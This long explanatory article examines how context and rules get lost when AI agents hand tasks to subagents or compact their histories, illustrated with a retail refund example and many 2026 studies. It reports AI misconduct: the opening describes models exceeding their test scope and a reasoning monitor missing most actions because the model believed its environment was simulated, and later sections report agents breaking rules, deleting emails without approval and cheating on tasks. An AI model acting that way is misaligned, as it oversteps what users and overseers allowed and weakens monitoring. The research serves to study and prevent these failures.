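Anthropic also wants partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable, since a model that gets stuck tends to look for other routes. This is sensible, but a check at the start could have missed the problem in both of these cases. The research model's target went down a day later, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target during the run. Opus 4.6 then tried eight times to abandon the task, but a faulty setting in Anthropic's harness prevented it. A working exit might have ended the incident there. When Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript with permission to end a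 broken task, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Better wording in the prompt would have reduced the danger but would not have revealed the fault. Anthropic now recommends that testers phrase boundaries as instructions rather than claims about the environment. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when a misconfigured machine makes the claim "You do not have internet access" false. Over a long run, though, an instruction may become less effective. The original transcript ran to almost 1,900 actions, and a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

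Monitoring the model's reasoning would have been a poor substitute for the connection test, because the same false premise can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

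## From one agent to another

In Anthropic's security tests, people wrote the false premise into the prompt. When an orchestrator passes a refund to its payment subagent, a model writes a new message for each customer. The retailer can't proofread ten thousand handoffs a week the way it can proofread a system prompt, so it has to decide in advance what its software passes on and in what form.

### How software hands over a task

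A handoff between agents takes four steps:

1. The sender selects what to pass. The orchestrator knows the conversation, the order and the returns policy. It writes a short brief, or the harness copies some or all of the history.
2. The harness builds the receiver's context from the subagent's own system prompt, its tool descriptions and whatever the sender selected.
3. The receiver acts on that text, and on any files or database entries that the sender has already changed.
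4. The receiver reports back, which is a second handoff in the opposite direction.

If the sender leaves a fact out, the receiver has to look it up again or do without it. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) calls what the sender passes on the "handoff view" and defines handoff debt as the extra effort that an insufficient view causes. The debt can take the form of repeated checks, reopened files, or doubt about what the first agent intended.

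Software differs in how much context it passes between agents by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent in Anthropic's coding tool starts fresh, while a "fork" inherits everything. The handbook recommends briefing subagents on the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the answer format, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The list is sensible but has no separate entry for unmet conditions, such as a missing approval.

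Handoffs can also fail when a subagent reports back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines search systems in which an orchestrator sends questions to a subagent, and finds that the orchestrator may not learn that a lookup failed unless the subagent reports it. Orchestrators also distrusted correct answers. One overruled a subagent that had correctly dated a novel to 2016, because it believed the book had come out in 2022. In the refund case, a subagent that finds no approval should report whether the approvals system had no entry or didn't respond. The orchestrator should ask the supervisor if there was no entry, and try again if the system didn't respond.

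### Four ways to pass on the work

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) compared four interfaces between a sending and a receiving model. They used coding agents, whose work persists in files, so the receiving model always inherited the edits made so far.

| Interface | What the receiver gets besides the files | Equivalent for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message, command and result, word for word | The whole customer conversation and every lookup |
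| Summary by the sender | The sending model's account of its work | The orchestrator's notes on the case |
| Summary by the receiver | The receiving model's own summary, written after reading the full history once | The subagent's notes on the transcript |
| Working files alone | A fixed message that another agent worked on the task | The order and payment records, with no account of the conversation |

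The researchers paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, so that each pair had a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one. One model began a task and the other took over partway through. The 500 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check whether a fix works. The researchers tested handoffs in both directions, with four interfaces and seven switching points, and also ran each model alone. This made 58 configurations per pair and 58,000 runs in all.

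To compare the interfaces, Ganz and colleagues calculated how much of the stronger model's advantage survived the handoff:

quality recovery = 100 × (R_handoff − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak)

R is the share of tasks solved, counting only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch to happen. A recovery of 0 means the handoff did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 means it did as well as the stronger model alone. In the Claude pair, the weaker model solved 60.7 per cent alone and the stronger 79.2. When the stronger model took over with the full history, the pair solved 69.2 per cent. That is a gain of 8.5 points out of a possible 18.5, or a recovery of 46 per cent. The paper's figure is 47 because it averages the recovery at each switching point.

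| Quality recovery, per cent | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47 | 36 | 50 | 79 |
| Summary by the sender | 60 | 40 | 56 | 72 |
| Summary by the receiver | 49 | 40 | 42 | 75 |
| Working files alone | 64 | 84 | 28 | 53 |

A stronger model taking over did best when it got only the files, and a weaker model did worst that way. Both model pairs show this reversal, and the confidence intervals for the difference between files alone and full history exclude zero in all four comparisons. The finer rankings are less certain. When the stronger model in the Claude pair took over, its pass rates with files alone and with the sender's summary differed by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Which model wrote the summary made no consistent difference. Ganz and colleagues ran each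 configuration only once per task, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

The full history was also expensive. In the Claude pair, a rescue by the stronger model cost $1.61 per task. Discarding everything at the switching point and starting again with the stronger model would have cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and solved more tasks.

### Why more context can make understanding worse

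More data can overload a supervisor. A stronger model taking over from a weaker one has a different problem, because it generates each step from everything in its context, including the weaker model's false leads. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may anchor on them, and their results fit that idea. With the full history, recovery in the Claude pair fell from 57 per cent for early switches to 39 per cent for late ones, while with files alone it fell only from 69 to 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because easier tasks often finish before a late switch.

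The full-history interface may add to the problem because no message marked the change of model, so the weaker model's reasoning appeared in the transcript as if the stronger model had produced it. When Ganz and colleagues added a message for the Claude pair stating that a different model had done the earlier work, recovery rose from 48 to 55 per cent. Removing the history or having the weaker model summarise it still worked better than labelling it.

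Changing agents is not necessarily harmful. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had successive agents play small text games with hidden rules. Agents that received the complete record of earlier rounds did as well as a single agent that had played every round. But the record contained only screens and actions, without the earlier agents' reasoning, and the agents before and after the handoff used the same model. The result is consistent with the view that poor reasoning in the history causes the harm, but the tasks are too different to settle the question.

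When a weaker model takes over from a stronger one, the history it inherits contains better reasoning than it would have produced itself. Without that history, it has to reconstruct what the stronger model had worked out, a case of what KC and Budathoki call handoff debt. Given only the files, the weaker Claude model took 1.6 times as many steps after the handoff as it did with the sender's summary, and the weaker GPT model took twice as many.

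*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested another interface, in which the receiving model could search the history in a log file and was told to start with the latest entries. Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a workstation, began tasks on two benchmarks and handed them to one of three stronger models. The log file gave higher accuracy than putting the full history in context in ten of 12 comparisons, the same accuracy in one and lower accuracy in one. When Kimi K3 took over late on the harder benchmark, DeepSWE, the log file raised accuracy from 37.2 to 50.4 per cent and cut the cost by more than half.

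In the opposite direction, when Qwen took over from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, it did better with the full history in context in seven of eight comparisons and equally well in the eighth. The results were mixed when it took over from GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because Sol does not expose its full reasoning, which left Qwen with less to use. AgentBaton thus finds much the same asymmetry as Ganz and colleagues did, but with other models and tasks. The log-file results also suggest that a stronger receiver can use a weaker model's history if it can choose what to read.

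The sending agent is bad at choosing when to hand over. Li and colleagues described the signs that work is ready to hand over: a substantial piece of work exists, a test has given useful feedback, and what remains is mostly local repair or checking. They then asked the stronger models to hand over when these signs appeared. Out of 113 tasks, Kimi K3 handed over none, GLM-5.3 handed over six, and GPT-5.6 Sol handed over all of them. A small separate model trained to detect the right moment worked better and cut costs by 65.9 per cent on average, although some pairs of models lost accuracy.

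The coding results do not show that the payment subagent needs only the order database, because every receiver in those experiments also got the original task statement, which contained the requirements. Ganz and colleagues also ran 535 tasks in which the user revealed the requirements one message at a time. On these tasks, a stronger Claude model taking over with the full history recovered 86 per cent of the quality gap. The researchers did not test the other interfaces on them, but a receiver without the history would have lacked requirements that existed nowhere else. Customers asking for refunds often reveal details gradually too. One may mention in her sixth message that she has already had 90 euros back, or that the machine replaced another faulty one.

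### Mentioning a rule and keeping it binding

A handoff can contain every relevant fact and still fail if it understates the importance of one of them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send out a summary of a supplier's security controls. A reviewer finds that the required security approval is missing, but the handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete later, so the next agent acknowledges the gap and tries to send the summary anyway.

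Sun and colleagues measured this in 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with the full context first correctly identified an unmet condition. A second model call then turned the finding into a handoff in one of several prescribed ways. Finally, an executor that saw the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy, chose an action from a list. The permissions never changed, so an action the reviewer knew was forbidden remained forbidden.

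The researchers describe a constraint by four fields:

z = (s, q, o, f)

Here s is the stop status (the action may not go ahead), q is the unmet prerequisite, o is the owner with the authority to resolve it, and f is the fallback, which the receiver may do in the meantime. For the refund, s is "do not pay", q is the supervisor's approval, o is the supervisor, and f is a request for approval. Sun and colleagues count a constraint as deactivated if the handoff omits information needed to act on it or turns the constraint into a caveat or something to check later.

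| Form of the handoff | Constraint deactivated, per cent | Forbidden action chosen, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint copied directly | 0 | 0 |
| Ownership deferral: the approval becomes something for the next agent to sort out | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Multi-hop compression: a summary of summaries | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Repeated remarks that the risk is low | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| A plan or deadline placed before the constraint | 65.3 | 29.2 |
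| Compression that preserves the record's structure | 27.8 | 0 |

Multi-hop compression damaged more constraints than ownership deferral did but led to about half as many forbidden actions, so counting forbidden actions alone would have missed much of the damage. One possible reason for the difference is that heavy compression leaves the executor with little information to act on, while ownership deferral can make the executor appear to own the decision.

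To test repairs, the researchers took 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, and gave each to two executor set-ups. Without repair, the executors chose the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs. With all four fields restored, they never did, and they recognised the constraint in 99.2 per cent of runs, up from 6.2 per cent. The stop status mattered most. In a separate test with newly generated handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero. Adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4 per cent, because the executors learned which approval was missing but not that it had to come first.

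Changing the executor's instructions worked almost as well as repairing the handoff. Prompting the executor to check for visible authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent, and a stricter prompt reduced them to zero. But 95.3 per cent of the handoffs still contained a deactivated constraint. In the retailer's system, a careful payment subagent would refuse to pay the 260 euros, and the note calling approval a formality would stay in the case file. An agent that picked up the case on Monday without the same prompt could pay the money.

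### How far these rates apply

The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. More importantly, the executor's standard instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so it was following instructions when it went ahead after a requirement had become a caveat. The 60.8 per cent figure therefore applies to a system in which the receiver completely trusts the sender's wording. Many real subagents may work that way, but the authorisation prompt shows how much the figure would change if the receiver were a little less trusting.

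The deactivation rates describe the text that the executor received, so they do not depend on the executor, but they do depend on the kinds of rewriting that the experimenters prescribed. The rate of 76.7 per cent applies to cases where a model deferred ownership, and does not measure how often an orchestrator would do so unprompted. The multi-hop chain was also a simulation that one model wrote in a single response.

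Forbidden actions still fell to zero when Sun and colleagues left out the fallback and kept the old recommended action. This is evidence that the repair did not work merely by giving the executor a better recommendation to follow.

Models differed widely. Averaged over all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on chose the forbidden action in 58.3 per cent of episodes. GPT-5.4 mini never chose it, although 22.7 per cent of its handoffs had deactivated the constraint. A retailer would have to test its own combination of models.

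Other research suggests that the same kind of loss occurs without these prescribed rewritings. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which handoff summaries kept facts but dropped the markers that restricted their use. It also cites a study of financial governance in which the weakening of policy facts rose from 0 per cent with a single agent to 85 per cent with an orchestrator and subagents.

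A structured record can still be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues had an orchestrator list each of the user's requirements with an exact quotation and a condition that code could check. Code then checked every final decision against the list. With no attacker involved, decisions that broke a requirement got through in 11.1 per cent of cases with one model and 16.7 per cent with another. The rates were lower with ordinary structured handoffs, at 2.8 and 8.3 per cent, though the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. A violation could pass the check only if the list was wrong or incomplete. The four fields have the same weakness, because a model can write "approval can follow" in the prerequisite field.

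### Finding where the information went missing

A receiver may lack a fact because the sender never had it or failed to pass it on. The receiver may also have the fact but misuse it. These three cases need different fixes, but they can look the same in the final result.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, found a way to tell them apart for one kind of fact. In their benchmark, a model builds an agent for a simulated business customer. An orchestrator interviews the customer and explores the systems, then delegates the programming to a coding subagent through two free-text fields, "task" and "context". Each call starts a new conversation, although the files persist. The finished agent has to read and return data under exact field names. A field name is either in a message or not, so the researchers could search the records and assign each failure to one of three causes:

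- a handoff loss, if the orchestrator had the name but never passed it to the subagent;
- an elicitation gap, if the orchestrator never obtained the name;
- an implementation error, if the subagent received the name and still got it wrong.

In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 was making an agent to check contracts. The orchestrator had the name under which documents would arrive, "file_data", but told the subagent only that the text would be "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished agent never read the contract it was supposed to check. It still returned answers and scored 0.37.

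Srivastava and colleagues found handoff losses in 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9 per cent. All 29 involved the format of attachments, and only 126 builds had attachments to read, so the rate among builds where this loss could occur was 23 per cent. The 25 failures over the format of the answers were not handoff losses, and a better brief would not have prevented them. In 19, the orchestrator had never obtained the required names, and in the other six the subagent made an error.

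The 29 builds are a lower bound. If the orchestrator passed on the field name after the subagent had already written the code, the researchers counted the failure as an implementation error. They also searched only for field names, so the count excludes builds where the orchestrator left out the reason for a rule, or something the customer had said, unless it also lost a field name.

Stronger models lost the field name less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 attachment builds each, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in four each and GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest model, in eight. The task also mattered, with 24 of the 29 losses occurring in contract checking, whose specification had no separate section on the data format. Contract-checking builds that lost the name averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others, but part of this gap is probably because weaker models made the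 builds with losses.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also built the same agents in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding tools. There the agent that wrote the code could read the specification file directly, and none of the 54 attachment builds failed to read its documents. Srivastava and colleagues now plan to give their subagent the specification as a file too. They have not reported results yet, but the change would address the failure directly, because the subagent would no longer depend on the orchestrator's paraphrase for the exact wording.

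### The refund rule in two records

In the coffee machine case, the customer wants the full 260 euros back despite the earlier refund of 90, and the 200-euro limit covers the order as a whole. The orchestrator could write this brief:

> Refund 260 euros to the customer's card for the returned coffee machine. The supervisor hasn't approved this yet, but approval can follow. The customer has been waiting since Monday, so please complete this today.

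The brief mentions the approval, so a check for the word would find nothing wrong. But "can follow" means the subagent no longer has to stop and wait for approval, the brief makes nobody responsible for it, and paying is the only action given. The deadline adds pressure to go ahead. The brief also omits the earlier 90 euros, so a subagent that follows it will overpay as well as break the rule.

A better record would look like this:

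| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not pay any further refund on this order |
| Prerequisite | A supervisor's approval for this order and amount, entered in the approvals system; none so far |
| Owner | The refunds supervisor on duty; no agent or customer can give this approval |
| Fallback | Place the case in the supervisor's queue and tell the customer that a decision is pending |
| Facts of the case | Price 260 euros; 90 already refunded; at most 170 left to refund |
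| Source of the rule | Returns policy, quoted word for word: the 200-euro limit covers all refunds on one order |

The last two rows go beyond the four fields, and the subagent needs both. If it knows about the general limit and the earlier 90 euros, but not that the limit covers the whole order, it will subtract 90 from 260 and pay without approval because the result, 170, is below 200. Without that rule, knowing about the 90 euros leads to a worse decision, since a subagent that didn't know about them would have stopped at 260.

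The retailer should not rely on the orchestrator to write the whole record. Ordinary code can copy the policy text and take the price and earlier refunds from the database, so the model only has to describe what the customer said. A payment tool that checks for approval would add protection if the record were still wrong.

The system also has to update the record when the facts change. If the supervisor approves a refund of 170 euros, the system should lift the stop status for that amount and enter her name and the time. If it only adds a note that she approved the refund, the subagent may keep refusing it.

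## When an agent's history is summarised

A handoff can also happen inside a single agent. Suppose the customer with the coffee machine argues with the refund agent for two days, while the agent looks up orders, delivery records and photographs of the damage. When the text nears the limit of the context window, the harness compacts it into a summary. The same model carries on with the same tools and the same permission to pay. But apart from its standing instructions and perhaps the last few messages, it has only the summary of those two days, much like a subagent that has just read an orchestrator's brief. The retailer is less likely to notice this handoff because nothing has visibly changed.

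### Trigger, summary, replacement, continuation

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the procedure in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose source code is public:

1. Codex has a threshold for each model, somewhat below the size of the context window. Compaction starts when the conversation crosses it.
2. Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt that requests a summary.
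3. The summary takes the place of the history in the agent's context.
4. The agent continues from the summary and adds new messages and results until it crosses the threshold again. The next summary then draws on the previous one, and no longer on the original conversation.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, call the product of Codex-style compaction a "handoff summary". The version they used for comparison keeps the user's earlier instructions in the context alongside this summary. Among other harnesses, Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as shortening large tool results, and some frameworks simply delete the oldest messages.

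Agents usually keep the full transcript in storage, so the harness could write a fresh summary from it for every new question. But Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, summarising a history of 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) into 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Most agents therefore work from the existing summary instead of the transcript. After a compaction, Codex warns users that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

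### What a summary cannot guarantee

The summarising model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows the next question. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, state the consequence formally. Let H be a history and C(H) its summary. Because the summary leaves things out, two different histories can produce the same one:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

Different histories can produce the same summary. An agent that sees only the summary can't work out the answer to a later question if that answer depends on which history occurred.

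Suppose that in H₁ the agent read in the returns policy that the 200-euro limit covers all refunds on an order, while in H₂ it read that the limit applies to each payment separately. Either history could lead to this summary:

> Coffee machine, 260 euros. 90 refunded last week, 170 outstanding. Refunds above 200 euros need a supervisor's approval.

The customer now asks for the 170 euros. The agent needs approval in the first case but not in the second. If it pays with probability p when it reads this summary, it makes a mistake with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50 per cent or more, however capable the model is. The agent could avoid the mistake by looking up the policy again, but nothing in the summary suggests that anything is missing.

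Tirmazi and colleagues prove a more general result by treating compaction as one-way communication, in which a sender transmits one message of limited length and a receiver uses it to answer a question the sender never saw. For any set of questions and any tolerable error rate, the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message. The lower bounds from decades of mathematical work on such messages therefore also apply to compaction.

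The equivalence also gives a standard for judging real summarisers. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether an item was on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording what belongs to a set, made far fewer errors at the same size. Few refund cases resemble a list of 15,000 items, but the comparison separates loss caused by limited space from loss caused by a language model's poor use of that space. The 200-euro rule takes about ten words, so limited space would rarely justify losing it.

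### What agents do when the rule is gone

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how compaction changes an agent's behaviour. In each test session, the agent received a rule, such as not to send email outside the company, then did a long series of harmless tasks, and finally was asked to do something that would break the rule. Chen tested nine rules on seven models under seven conditions, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 1,323 sessions. Ordinary code, rather than another model, checked whether the agent's final action had the prohibited effect.

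No model broke a rule while the full history was in view. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30 per cent of sessions. The rate was 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. Agents that had never received a rule took the prohibited action in 47 per cent of sessions, so compaction undid roughly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

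For five of the models, a separate language model judged whether the compacted text still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 sessions where it survived, but broke it in 38 per cent of the 315 sessions where it did not. These counts include both ordinary compaction and deliberate attacks. When three other models judged a smaller set of 81 sessions, the rates based on their majority verdicts were nearly the same, at 0 and 40 per cent.

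Long conversations can also weaken a model's attention to its instructions, so Chen checked whether length alone explained the violations. GLM-5.1 followed the rules throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when given a summary that left the rule out. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. At least for this model, the missing rule caused the violations.

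Violations rose by 50 points for five local rules that an organisation might set for itself, such as a spending limit of $100, but by only 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Developers train models to refuse requests that break these norms, and that training stays in the weights when the context is compacted. The model has had no such training for the 200-euro limit. A retailer that tested its agent only on well-known dangers could therefore conclude that compaction does no harm.

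Chen also had three models write summaries for one another, using the five local rules and 15 runs for each combination.

| Violations, per cent | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek writes the summary | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM writes the summary | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude writes the summary | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but broke the rules in more than half of its runs when it worked from another model's. The summarising model affected violations more than the acting model did. Averaged over the acting models, the violation rate ranged from 9 per cent with GLM's summaries to 60 per cent with DeepSeek's, while the averages for the acting models ranged only from 29 to 55 per cent. Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend only on the summarising model, since Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek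 after reading DeepSeek's summaries. A retailer that assigned the summaries to a cheaper model could make its agent less obedient without changing the agent itself.

The effect also depended on where the rule was stored. When Chen placed it in a system message that the harness preserves, compaction caused no additional violations. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in the result of a tool call. The 200-euro rule would therefore be fairly safe in the retailer's system prompt, but compaction would make the agent more likely to violate a supervisor's message on the second day, such as "pay nothing more on this order until I've seen the photographs".

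Chen built the harness, but the effect also appeared in published software. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory component for agents, violations reached 95 per cent for DeepSeek and 70 per cent for GLM, in 20 runs each.

### Why the loss rates differ so much

Three other studies measured how many rules survive in the summary, with very different results.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. One step of their analysis extracted 269 constraints that users had stated, and another checked whether the next summary kept the substance of each. About 81 per cent survived, or 75.5 per cent according to a second judging model. The losses were uneven:

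- 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, which specify what to build;
- 35.9 per cent of process instructions, which specify how to work;
- 36.8 per cent of scope exclusions, which specify what to leave alone.

Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent has to know what feature it is building, but it can keep working without knowing which files it must not touch. A lost prohibition is also harder to recover than a lost goal, because the half-finished program on disk may show what the user wanted but won't show a prohibition that the agent has obeyed.

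*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, by Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), gives a much worse figure. The researchers took 20 files of standing agent instructions from public software projects and compressed them by half in each of five rounds, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code's compaction prompt. The model kept 53 per cent of the safety rules after the first round and 10 per cent after the fifth.

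*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest average. It studied "side constraints", instructions that limit how an agent may carry out a task without changing the task itself. In conversations of about 100,000 tokens, the compaction methods it tested kept an average of only 17 per cent of these constraints.

| Study | Text to compress | What the researchers counted | Result |
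|---|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues | Real coding sessions | Constraints whose substance the next summary kept | 81 per cent kept |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Files of standing instructions, repeatedly halved | Safety rules whose key words survived | 53 per cent kept, then 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Long transcripts with a rule added | Constraints whose meaning survived | 17 per cent kept |
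| Chen | Artificial sessions with a tight limit on summary length | Prohibited actions | 30 per cent violations |

Part of the gap comes from how much the summariser could cut besides the rules. A coding session is full of command output and file contents, which the summariser can cut first. A file of standing instructions contains little that is safe to remove, so halving it puts the rules at risk. Zerhoudi and colleagues also checked for key words, whereas Salle and colleagues accepted any wording that would still lead an agent to follow the constraint.

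The age of the rule matters too. Wang and colleagues normally put the rule in the first message. In one of their three data sets, the rule was followed by about 128 separate conversations joined together, and a summariser might reasonably have treated a rule from the first of them as lapsed. In a different data set, with only 10,000 tokens, the better methods kept about 90 per cent of the rules. The average also includes methods that keep only the last five turns or delete words by a formula, and these kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the material.

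Artificial material does not fully explain the difference from the real Claude Code sessions. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints written by software users, using transcripts of agents that had worked under those constraints, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent. Different summarising models and prompts probably account for some of the remaining difference.

Summaries are also more likely to omit a rule when the harness sets a tighter length limit. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and the violation rate rose from 7 to 28 per cent.

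Repeated summarising makes the loss worse because a later summary cannot restore what an earlier one omitted. In Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78 per cent over four compactions. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern when agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the compaction prompt included an explicit instruction to provide constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

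For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, more frequent compaction did not measurably change how well the agents did the work, so a developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed that rules were missing. Some of the agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they started.

The 81 per cent figure from real users is the best available estimate for one compaction in an ordinary working session. A retailer should give more weight to the loss of over a third of scope exclusions, because the instruction "do not pay without approval" is more like a scope exclusion than a feature requirement. None of the figures in the table comes from customer service, where the agent leaves fewer files that could be used to reconstruct what people said.

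### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, wrote on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly delete messages from her inbox. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can act on a user's accounts. The case has become a standard illustration of the danger of compaction, and Wang and colleagues cite her post as a motive for their research, but they do not establish that compaction caused the deletions. An agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its context, so the case is a possible but unconfirmed example.

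Wang and colleagues did show that compaction can produce this outcome. They told an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary no longer contained the instruction to wait.

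The instruction disappeared in 75 of the 100 sessions, but in most of those the agent still left the emails alone. Even when the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. One reason may be that the summary had also changed the task. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

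Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected compaction prompts from 29 agent systems and found that 21 contain requests for decisions or next steps. Codex's prompt, for instance, includes the line "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". To comply, the summarising model has to make plans, which the agent later reads in the same document as the facts.

Min and Chen examined 270 runs in which agents using OpenClaw's summariser carried out tasks in simulated apps. Of the summary entries that listed open tasks, 67.7 per cent had no source in any tool result or earlier summary. This figure overstates how much the model invented, because the researchers did not accept the user's request as a source, so an entry that correctly repeated it could count as unsupported.

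The failed runs are stronger evidence. Min and Chen excluded nine that failed because of a faulty task and traced each of the other 35 back to the action that had gone wrong. In 29 of them, the agent took that action to carry out a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool result, and three contradicted a tool result. The 35 runs covered only ten scenarios, so the proportion is rough.

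The most common fault, which occurred in 15 runs, was an entry that changed the meaning of the user's task. One user wanted the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. The harness never compressed the user's request in these tests, so the agent acted on the wrong version even though the original was still in its context. This makes it less surprising that repeating the instruction failed to protect the inbox in every session.

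The refund agent could make the same mistake if a customer asks how much she would get back for the machine and the summary lists "refund 260 euros" as the next step.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most direct fix is to stop relying on the summariser to preserve rules. In a method that Chen calls constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, and the inserted text averaged about 47 tokens. An agent that refused everything would also have no violations, so Chen also tested permitted actions, such as a purchase below the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99 per cent of these permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent for agents that had the rule in an uncompressed history.

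A person or a program first has to recognise the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any side constraint into a register, which the harness attached to the summary. The register contained more than 90 per cent of the constraints in each of the three data sets. With the register attached, agents chose the compliant answer in 93 to 96 per cent of two-choice test questions. With the summary alone, they did so in about 54 per cent, which is little better than chance.

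Rules are hardest to recognise when they are phrased as facts. Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules in several grammatical forms. GPT-5.4 mini recognised all of the rules phrased as commands but only 62 per cent of those phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When the researchers instead had the model estimate whether removing a sentence could make some action unsafe, it recognised 90 per cent of the statements and did slightly worse on the other forms. Similarly, in the retailer's policy, "never refund more than 200 euros without approval" is obviously a rule, but "the limit covers all refunds on one order" reads like background information.

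The register needs updating, like the record that an orchestrator passes to a subagent. Otherwise, the harness will keep inserting "do not pay" after the supervisor has approved the refund. Attackers can also exploit compaction to make an agent lose its rules, and pinning reduces that risk but does not remove it.

Pinning does not prevent invented plans. To remove these, Min and Chen had a separate model check every summary entry and delete any without a source, which raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent. The retailer would have to adapt this check, because the check accepts only tool results and earlier summaries as sources and might delete an instruction that a supervisor gave partway through the conversation.

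Another approach postpones the choice of what to keep until the next request arrives. Yang and colleagues keep the full history and, when a user sends a new request, select the parts that seem relevant to it, along with all the user's earlier messages. Their method uses records of which passages the model attended to in earlier steps. Chai and colleagues store the model's internal representation of the old text and bring back the relevant blocks, which raised success on a set of long programming tasks from 43.8 per cent with compaction alone to 48.4 per cent. Both methods need access to the model's inner workings, which a retailer that rents a model through an interface usually doesn't have.

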